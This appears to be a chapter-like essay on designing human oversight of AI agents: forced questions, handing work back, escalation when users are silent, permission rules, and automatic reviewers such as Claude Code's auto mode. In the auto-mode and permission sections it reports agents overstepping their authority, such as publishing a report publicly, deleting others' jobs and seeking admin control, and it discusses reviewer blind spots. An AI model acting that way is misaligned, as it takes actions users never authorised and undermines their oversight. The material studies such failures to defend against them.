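In design, friction is anything that deliberately slows the user. The main argument for using it only at selected points is that attention is scarce and few of an agent's steps matter much. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises interrupting users when they are about to accept the agent's work, instead of adding work to every earlier step. For example, a reviewer might have to name the failure she expects before seeing a test result, or give a reason based on evidence before accepting a risky change.

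Studies of ordinary use offer some indirect support. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used a language model to classify 250,000 conversations and found friction in about half of them. Productive friction, which led to clarification, refinement or learning, was concentrated in high-stakes, non-routine tasks. But this friction arose in conversation, and nobody had added it on purpose.

*From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) compared more and less productive sessions and found almost the same rate of friction per turn in both. In productive sessions, 44 per cent of the agent's turns included a probing question, against 27 per cent in unproductive ones. Both kinds of session averaged 1.81 such questions, but productive sessions were about half as long. The paper suggests that the agent's questions help when they expose an ambiguity early and spare the user repairs later. Some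 sessions may also have been short because their tasks were simpler.

One objection to forced engagement is that it takes attention from the primary task. Participants in the experiments on meals and plans had no other work waiting, so the results don't include the time it takes to find your place in a paragraph after an interruption. A deadline makes this worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that adding a forced step without relaxing an impossible deadline may leave less time to think about the most serious cases.

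Users may also resent the demand or find a way round it. Of the 12 people whom Ghosh and colleagues interviewed separately, only two preferred everyday tools without a forced question, but one of them complained that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process". Someone busy with other work would probably be less patient. Experienced reviewers can easily evade a required explanation by learning to type meaningless text. De Jong adds that experts may find the exercise tedious, and that companies may switch to rival tools that don't slow their staff down.

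Like approval prompts, forced questions may become routine even for willing users. De Jong also suggests that people who reflect only when prompted may lose the habit of reflecting unprompted. The experiments were too short to show how fast either happens. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average and the one on plans about an hour, while the analyst would use her agent for years.

### Fifty questions or one

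Suppose the analyst's agent takes 50 steps to compile the report, and the software asks her a question about each one. She needs 30 seconds to look at the step and answer, and another 20 to get back to her sentence. Suppose instead that the software holds all the agent's messages to colleagues until she answers one harder question. That takes her two minutes, including the time to check the northern folder.

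As before, assume that one report in five contains an error, and that with either design she would catch half of these errors in time. Each design then prevents the harm from one error in every ten reports.

| | A question at every step | One question before the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per report | 50 | 1 |
| Time per question, including getting back to writing | 50 seconds | 140 seconds |
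| Total time per report | 42 minutes | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| Harm per error that would justify the time | 7 hours | 23 minutes |

Asking at every step would use up all of the 41 minutes that the agent is assumed to save on each report. Its one real advantage is that she could catch the wrong figure before the agent calculated growth from it. But correcting a formula is quick, and the harm she can't undo begins with the message to the northern manager. Even if 50 questions led her to catch every error instead of half, the extra 39 minutes would be worthwhile only if each additional error she caught would otherwise have lost her more than about six and a half hours. She would also probably give the later questions less thought than the first few.

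The single question has to be specific. A user is likely to answer "Have you checked the figures?" with another "yes". Asking "Does northern sales growth use gross or net figures?" would expose the mistake, but the software would have to detect that the choice matters.

She could make the question less dependent on the software by answering first, as in the meal experiment. Before the agent starts, while she still has attention to spare, she takes a minute to write down whether she expects each region to be up or down. When the messages are ready, the software shows her predictions beside the agent's results and prompts her to explain any mismatch. If she had expected the north to fall, 9 per cent growth would be hard to approve without checking. None of these experiments tested this combination. It would also fail if she had expected a recovery, because the wrong figure would match her prediction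 and make her more confident in it.

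## Handing work back to the user

A forced question makes the analyst think about the northern figure, but the agent still does the work. Adaptive handback returns part of the work to the user when a stated condition is met. For example, the agent might fill in four regions and leave the north to the analyst because it found two sales columns and couldn't tell which she wanted.

Designers have two reasons to make an agent hand work back to the user. One is to get help with a case the agent can't handle, so it should return difficult work as soon as it gets stuck. The other is to keep the user practised and alert, so it should return ordinary work when she has attention to spare. The best experimental evidence is about alertness.

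### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, reused the simulated cockpit from the complacency experiments. Participants again did two jobs by hand while catching the gauge faults that the software missed, this time over three 30-minute sessions.

In the middle of the second session, the "model-based" group took over the gauges for ten minutes and then returned them to the software. The researchers chose that moment in advance, regardless of how each person was doing. In the "performance-based" group, only people whose detection rate had fallen below a set standard took over. In the control groups, the software kept the gauges throughout.

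In the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught few of the faults the automation missed. After the ten minutes of manual control, both handback groups caught significantly more of them than the control participants did.

*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects earlier papers by the same team, including what appears to be a first account of this experiment, with 18 people who were not pilots. Detection of faults averaged about 35 per cent before the handback and about 62 per cent after it. In the first ten minutes after the software resumed, the handback groups caught about 60 per cent of the faults, compared with about 30 per cent for the controls.

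The two handback groups improved by about the same amount, but this doesn't show that the choice of trigger is unimportant. The standard for the performance-based group was 57 per cent and the average was about 35, so most of its members probably got the gauges back and had nearly the same treatment as the other group.

The benefit faded over the following blocks. According to another paper in the collection, detection fell at about the same rate as at the start, so the ten minutes seem to have refreshed people's attention without changing their habits. When another group got the gauges back twice, detection stayed higher for longer. Experienced pilots also improved after a handback, although they had been better at monitoring to begin with. None of these experiments gave the control groups a different kind of break, which might have helped too.

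If the effect is this brief, the analyst should compile one region by hand just before she checks the other four. The choice of region also matters. People in the cockpit took over the same task they later had to monitor, but if the analyst compiles a region that had no returns, she may check the north more carefully and still not think of returns.

### What could trigger a handback

Most research on what should trigger a handoff comes from cockpits and warships, where the aim is usually to move work from an overloaded person to a machine. An agent could use the same triggers to decide when to return work to the user.

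One trigger is a critical event, such as an unusual figure. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, considers it the most straightforward to build, because the software only has to detect the event. But someone has to define the event well, and it may occur when the user cannot deal with it. If the agent returned every region whose sales had changed by more than 10 per cent, it would keep the north, where sales grew by 9 per cent. A threshold of 5 per cent would return the north, along with every other region whose sales had changed by more than that.

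A trigger based on the user's performance requires knowing how well she is doing. The cockpit researchers could count the missed faults because they had programmed them all, but nobody tells the analyst which silent errors she missed. De Greef and Arciszewski's *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* compared each officer's view of the ships and aircraft on the radar with the software's view, and measured how quickly officers dealt with the differences. Neither measure was good enough alone, because significant events were rare and reaction times varied widely. A difference between the two views also doesn't show whether the officer or the software is wrong.

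Workload is another possible trigger. Software can estimate it from heart rate or pupil size, but de Greef and Arciszewski point out that the body responds late to changes in workload. Someone making extra effort may also show strain while still performing well. Counting the items a person has to handle is less intrusive. In one of their experiments, 18 students rated their workload higher with 19 radar contacts than with nine, and higher still with 34, although the busier scenarios also contained more hostile contacts. The analyst's software could measure how fast she types, but a pause might mean she is free or struggling with a sentence.

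How much of the task the system reassigns after a trigger also matters. The dissertation *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* tested heart-rate and performance triggers, each with a complete or partial change in who did the task. The heart-rate trigger with a partial change led to nearly 114 per cent more errors than the other combinations.

An agent can also hand work back when it is uncertain, but this works only if it recognises its own uncertainty. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that language models misjudge their own accuracy and differ widely in how readily they refer a decision to a person. Switching to a new model could therefore change how much work a company's staff get back, even if the rule for handing work back stays the same.

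*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested agents on tasks that lacked necessary information. With complete information, they passed 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks, but when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing, they passed only 4 to 24 per cent. Training improved one model's judgement about when to ask, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task. Anthropic found that 35 per cent of Claude Code's stops in ordinary use were to offer a choice between approaches and 13 per cent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

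A fixed schedule returns work to the user at set times, regardless of the state of the agent or the user. An overconfident agent can't prevent the handback, and the user can plan for it, so a schedule is the natural choice for giving her practice. But it may return a part of the task she already knows well, an hour before her deadline.

de Greef and Arciszewski argue for combining triggers, and how a designer combines them makes a large difference. Suppose two independent triggers each detect 80 per cent of the cases that should go back. If the agent waits for both, it returns only 64 per cent of those cases. If either is enough, it returns 96 per cent, but it also returns more work unnecessarily.

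### Switching too often

A sensitive trigger can cause the same work to pass back and forth between the agent and the user. Suppose the agent returns a cell whenever it estimates the chance of an error at more than 10 per cent, and its estimates vary between 9 and 11 per cent. The analyst would get one cell, the agent would take the next, and she would get another a moment later. Each time, she would need 20 seconds to get back to her sentence, plus time to see how far the agent had got.

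Experiments suggest that switches between person and machine should be minutes apart rather than seconds, though nobody has established a safe interval for office work. Inagaki describes an experiment in which a tracking task switched between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and the very short cycles disrupted performance. In another experiment, in Morrison's collection, a tracking task switched three to ten times in 20 minutes, and preliminary results showed worse performance with more switches. In 1991, Parasuraman and colleagues found that 24 people did no worse when they resumed a task by hand if the switches were ten minutes apart.

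Designers can prevent rapid switching by setting two thresholds. The agent might return a region to the user when its estimated chance of error exceeds 15 per cent and take it back only when the estimate falls below 5 per cent, with at least ten minutes between changes. Returning a whole region instead of a single cell would also help.

The preliminary results in Morrison's collection suggest that switching did less harm when people controlled it themselves. But in another experiment in the collection, tired participants who were managing fuel badly seldom turned on the automation that could have helped them. An agent could propose a handback and let the analyst postpone it, so she doesn't have to remember to ask for work.

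Both sides also need to know who is doing what. Inagaki recounts the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya. The pilot had accidentally set the autopilot to abort the landing, then tried to descend while the autopilot was set to climb, and each applied more force against the other. In the spreadsheet, the analyst might correct the northern figure to 1.0 million, and the agent might then refresh the sheet and restore 1.2 million. The agent should therefore show which regions it has returned to her and leave them alone until she gives them back.

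### The average effect

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. Effects are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean the adaptive version did better.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Noticing and handling failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
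| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

An effect of 0.35 means that the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 64 per cent of people without it. But the studies include both systems that take work from busy people and systems that return it, and the first kind could account for much of the fall in workload. These averages are therefore only a rough guide to the effects of handing work back.

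Triggers based on the user's state had the largest effects, and those based on performance had the smallest and least consistent. Johnson suggests that people may be frustrated when a system steps in because they have made a mistake. The analyst might feel punished if an agent returned work to her because she had missed an error.

None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two tested manual performance soon afterwards; one found no difference and the other found a slight decline. Adaptive handback may well preserve skills, but so far the evidence supports only a benefit to alertness.

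### The hardest cases come back

When an agent returns only the work it can't do, the user gets a sample biased toward hard cases. Anthropic's data on clarification showed that Claude Code stops to ask more often on complex tasks. The analyst might get one ordinary figure in 20 wrong but do much worse on the few the agent couldn't handle.

These cases may also come up when the user has the least time for them. If the northern office sends its figures late and in an unfamiliar format, the agent is more likely to get stuck, and the analyst is more likely to be close to her deadline. Inagaki quotes a similar warning from William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive automation, that people who most need a machine's help have little attention left for managing it.

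Reviewing only exceptions also gives the analyst poor practice. To recognise an odd figure, the analyst needs to know what ordinary ones look like, but the agent handles those. Even if it returns the difficult cases, the agent still needs to return a few easy ones on a schedule.

### When a handback is worthwhile

The agent's uncertainty alone can't settle whether it should return a case, because the user may be even more likely to get it wrong. In Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, the choice between a person and a machine depends on how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and what each outcome costs. A simpler version for handback is to return the work if

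(agent's error chance − user's error chance) × loss from an error > cost to the primary task.

Suppose an error in the northern figure would take 100 minutes to fix, and the agent has a 0.10 chance of making one. If the agent interrupts the analyst mid-sentence and just hands her the northern row, she might have a 0.25 chance of making one. Handing the work back would then add 15 minutes to the expected repair time, so the agent should keep it, even without counting the time she would spend on it.

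A good briefing could change the answer. The agent could tell her that it has found gross sales of 1.2 million and returns of 0.2 million, and ask which measure the report uses. If that lowers her chance of error to 0.04, the handback saves an expected (0.10 − 0.04) × 100, or 6 minutes, and is worthwhile if it takes less than 6 minutes from her writing. If she needs two minutes to read the briefing, one to decide and 20 seconds to get back to her sentence, the total of 3 minutes and 20 seconds is acceptable. If a deadline made each of those minutes twice as valuable, the interruption would be equivalent to losing 6 minutes and 40 seconds, and the agent should not interrupt her.

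| Situation | Agent's error chance | User's error chance | Loss from an error | Hand back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared user | 0.10 | 0.25 | 100 | No |
| Briefed user | 0.10 | 0.04 | 100 | If the cost is below 6 |
| Briefed user, more serious error | 0.10 | 0.04 | 500 | If the cost is below 30 |
| Briefed user, overconfident agent | 0.10, but it estimates 0.01 | 0.04 | 100 | The agent wrongly keeps the work |

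The last row describes the analyst's problem. An agent that underestimates its chance of error will keep the cases it should return, and it can't write a useful briefing about a choice it hasn't noticed. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI model that can pass its work to a stronger one. In simulations, this method also failed when the model's confidence poorly predicted whether it would succeed.

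A briefing starts from the agent's view of the problem, so it can mislead the user. It should show the source figures beside the question. Sidekick's automatic pause at least comes with a replay of what the agent did. An alert alone leaves the user to act before she understands the problem, as drivers often did when they took over the driving.

The agent could also look for the company's definition of sales in last quarter's report, which may be less disruptive than asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models an agent that, when it has nothing else to do, decides whether to search again or ask a person based on how many searches have failed. An agent with other work to do may ask sooner, which increases the demand on the person. Asking sooner makes sense for one agent, which can work while it waits, but several such agents could overwhelm the analyst with questions.

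The rule also leaves out the value of practice. Suppose that compiling one region takes the analyst 12 minutes and raises her chance of catching an error elsewhere in the report from 35 to 62 per cent, as in the cockpit. If one report in five contains an error, she would catch an extra 0.054 errors per report. Counting only the benefit of alertness, she would recover the 12 minutes only if each caught error saved her about 222 minutes. Any skill she kept would lower that figure, but the cockpit results may not apply to spreadsheets at all.

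### When nobody answers

The calculation assumes that the analyst responds. In practice, she may be in a meeting, or the agent's question may be behind another window.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes an early set of personal agents at the University of Southern California. Each agent, called Friday, rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. It learned from past decisions when to act alone and when to ask.

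In the first version, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer while the user's colleagues sat in a meeting room, not knowing whether he was coming. The researchers then gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday acted alone. This worked better at first, but one agent mistakenly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.

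The researchers replaced the fixed time limit with a planned sequence. Friday could ask the user, postpone the meeting to allow more time, ask again and finally decide for itself. It chose the sequence by weighing how good each party's decision was likely to be, how likely the user was to answer by a given time, and the drawbacks of waiting and postponing. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents made many thousands of consistently sensible decisions over several months, though "sensible" is the designers' own judgement. Users could also forbid particular actions.

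Suppose the analyst's agent asks her about the northern figure before it writes to the manager, and there is a 60 per cent chance that she answers within ten minutes. As before, an error wastes 100 minutes, and the chance of an error is 4 per cent if she decides and 10 per cent if the agent does. Waiting until she eventually answers would waste another 15 minutes of other people's time. Telling the manager to expect the question at five o'clock would waste only two minutes, assuming she answers by then.

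| If she hasn't answered after ten minutes | Expected loss in minutes |
|---|---|
| The agent decides and sends the message | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 |
| The agent waits as long as necessary | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (4 + 15) = 10 |
| The agent postpones the message and asks again | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (4 + 2) = 4.8 |

Buying time is the best choice here because a short delay does little harm, but in some emergencies the machine should act on its own. Inagaki describes a combat aircraft system that warns the pilot to pull up when the plane is about to hit the ground. If the pilot doesn't respond, the computer takes control and pulls up, because waiting would be fatal.

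The analyst's agent is in nearly the opposite position, so it should hold the message if she doesn't reply. The same applies if an automatic reviewer returns the agent to manual approval while she is away. Meanwhile, the agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on her answer, such as the other four regions.

If the user still hasn't answered by the deadline, the agent can leave the northern row blank and mark the company total as incomplete. She may have to explain the gap to her boss, but anyone who opens the spreadsheet will see that a figure is missing.

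## Letting software review and limit the agent

The agent will leave the northern row blank when nobody answers only if someone set that rule before it started. The analyst can make many other decisions at that point, while she has attention to spare, and let software apply them as she writes. Software can restrict what the agent can do, and an automatic reviewer can assess each action as it comes up. Both work as well at the end of a long afternoon as at the start, but neither ensures that the northern figure is correct.

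### Limits that hold while the analyst writes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* distinguishes between rules, which determine which actions an agent may take, and isolation, which controls what an action can reach once it runs. The analyst could use either, along with a few other limits.

| Limit | In the analyst's job | What it contains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | The agent can read the regional folders but not change them | It can't erase an office's records | It can copy the wrong column |
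| Isolated workspace | It works on a copy of the spreadsheet | The wrong figure stays out of the shared version | She may release the copy without noticing |
| Drafts in place of sent messages | It writes to colleagues but can't send | The northern manager never sees the question about growth | She may send the draft herself |
| Spending limit | It can spend $50 in total on market data | A mistaken purchase wastes at most $50 | It can still waste $50 |
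| Undo | The software saves a version before each change | She can restore the spreadsheet | She has to notice the error first |

Drafts help her most, raising her chance of catching the error in time from 10 to 40 per cent, as the two-minute delay did in the earlier example. But the manager will answer later, which matters if she needs the answer before her deadline.

A limit on an agent's spending should apply to the total. If the limit is only $50 per purchase, an agent that repeats a mistaken $50 order ten times spends $500.

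Isolation takes more work to set up. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes a Claude Code option that isolates commands from other files and the network, and a rule that lets the program write only to the folder where it started. Anthropic calls isolation safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. The analyst's agent needs access to shared folders and a way to reach colleagues, so she would have to make several exceptions.

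Undo can also cover a whole run. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems for coding agents, including YoloFS, which blocks nothing. After every command, YoloFS shows the agent a summary of what changed and lets it reverse the changes. The user receives the staged result at the end and can review everything in one sitting. This works for files, but messages have to remain drafts until the user reviews them.

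### When people decide to decide later

Limits set beforehand help only if people make the decisions themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and banking. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task.

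One group approved or refused every action. For another group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approving every action | Automatic review | Rules set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts during the day | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
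| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Seconds spent, including setting rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This left most decisions to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The automatic reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people approved 46 per cent of them. Even a reviewer that identifies the right actions can achieve little if it leaves the decision to users who tend to approve them.

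The simulation put nobody's money or data at risk, and the gap between rules and automatic review was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so feeling in control is a weak indicator of how well a design protects people.

Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient while asking about new ones. Another suggestion is to give the user a short countdown to cancel a reversible action. A countdown is little use to someone in the middle of a paragraph, but she can still undo the action when she finishes. If the analyst's rule is "never send, always draft", the agent doesn't need to ask her about each message, as it would under "ask me before sending".

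### How auto mode works

Commercial agents often make people choose between burdensome approvals and automated decisions that they can't easily see into or control, according to a survey by Michael and Roesner that *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites. Anthropic has published unusually detailed documentation of its automated option, auto mode. In Claude Code, an action goes through these steps:

1. **The user's own rules apply first.** A "deny" rule blocks the action and an "ask" rule produces a prompt, Anthropic explains, whatever the reviewer would have decided.
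2. **Routine work goes ahead.** The agent can read files and edit most files in its working folder without review.
3. **A second AI model reviews the rest.** It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. Nor does it receive the contents of files or web pages, which might contain hostile instructions.
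4. **The reviewer decides in two stages.** A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and the model reasons at length only about the actions it flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Both stages together blocked 0.4 per cent.

By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as sending sensitive data outside the company, deleting cloud storage in bulk and destroying files that existed before the session. Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public site instead. In another, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed other people's training jobs. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent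 tried to get full administrative control.

The user can also state a limit in the conversation. If the analyst types "don't send anything", the reviewer blocks messages until she lifts the restriction. But the reviewer finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, so it can be lost when the software compresses a long session, as apparently happened to Summer Yue's instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

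A blocked agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, so most blocks don't interrupt the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. Independent false alarms should rarely cause this, since at a rate of 0.4 per cent, twenty would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems. When manual approval returned, the analyst would have to judge an unfamiliar action after an afternoon in which she had no reason to follow the agent.

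### From programmers to office workers

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March as a preview for Team customers, and by July all Claude Code users could choose it. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that it became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Users who had set a different default kept it. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

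On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Many people who use those apps don't write software. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* describes a merger that brings its office agent into ordinary chat, so an analyst could now have an automatic reviewer without having chosen one.

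### Comparing the flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

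Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. The gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested. This fits the finding that professional testers approved most dangerous commands, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference.

Users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Chad Kunsman, an engineer interviewed in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. If many people do the same, sessions with manual approval will contain more chances to do serious damage, however well people review the agent's actions. The bias could also run the other way, because auto mode encourages longer sessions, in which more can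 go wrong.

Comparing only flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes look different. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, ten of which contain serious unrequested harm, and the safety system flags all of the harmful ones. If it also flags 150 harmless manual sessions and 400 harmless auto sessions, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 10 out of 160 (6.3 per cent) for manual approval and 10 out of 410 (2.4 per cent) for auto mode. The system could flag more harmless auto sessions if, for example, a blocked action made a flag more likely. To measure the reviewer's effect, Anthropic would need to assign similar work to the two modes at random and check unflagged sessions too.

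### What the reviewer doesn't know

The hardest part of reviewing an agent's actions is determining what the user has agreed to. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

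Vague requests make this worse. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that its auto mode let through most of the actions that exceeded the user's authority.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to find out why. In one, the user asks an agent to delete old experiment files from a range of job tickets but doesn't say whose files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 actions that exceeded the agent's authorization, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had found.

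The researchers then added a sentence stating the agent's limits, such as whose files it could delete, and had each product's reviewer judge the same actions again.

| | Excessive actions allowed, original request | Excessive actions allowed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
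| Codex (OpenAI) | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not make up for the missing sentence. For Codex and Qwen Code, it allowed a slightly larger number of excessive actions than the usual reviewer. For Claude Code, it allowed fewer, but only because it often refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block. It also blocked far more legitimate work.

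Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 runs. However, Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so the sentences always covered the right point. The analyst has no answer key, and she didn't think to mention returns.

Auto mode would probably let her agent's mistake through at every stage. Entering 1.2 million is an ordinary edit in the working folder, so the reviewer would not examine it. The reviewer would examine the message to the northern manager, but it checks for dangerous or unauthorised actions. A polite question based on the wrong sales figure is not dangerous, and she told the agent to ask colleagues for missing information.

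### Less work and less contact

An automatic reviewer is still very useful to a busy person because it checks the sixtieth action as carefully as the first, without taking her away from her writing. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. At that rate, the analyst in the earlier example would be interrupted about seven times instead of 60.

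But a second model is not a fully independent check, because it can misread a vague request the same way the agent does. Suppose one report in five contains an error. If a reviewer checked figures as well as actions and caught half of the errors, 10 per cent of reports would still be wrong. If four-fifths of the errors came from requests that both models misread the same way, the reviewer could catch only half of the remaining errors, and 18 per cent of reports would still be wrong.

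Fewer interruptions also mean less contact with the work. A manager at Garner Health told Vorwerck that employees "don't have to monitor their agents for hours on end anymore". That saves time, but users also lose the information they got from each prompt about what the agent was doing. Some researchers argue that oversight skills fade without practice, and an automatic reviewer gives people even less of it. Anthropic also says that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the agent may be less likely to ask questions such as "Gross or net?"

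### What the analyst still has to decide

Only the analyst can say what the report is meant to measure. She has to give instructions such as "Sales means net of returns" before the agent chooses a column. Instructions of this kind helped agents most in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

She should also decide what goes out in her name. Two engineers in Vorwerck's article use auto mode for nearly everything, but one doesn't let it approve Slack messages or emails, and the other checks each code review Claude writes for him before it goes out.

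Anthropic gives similar advice and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. For office work, its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* advises users to "stay close" when a task involves money, messages sent in their name or important files. The guide also prohibits some actions in every mode, including purchases and permanent deletions.

It is hard to watch the agent closely while writing a report, so the analyst should leave these decisions until she pauses. The agent can fill in a copy of the spreadsheet and draft its messages while she writes. When she finishes a section, she can open the northern folder, compare both sales columns with the draft, and decide whether to send it.
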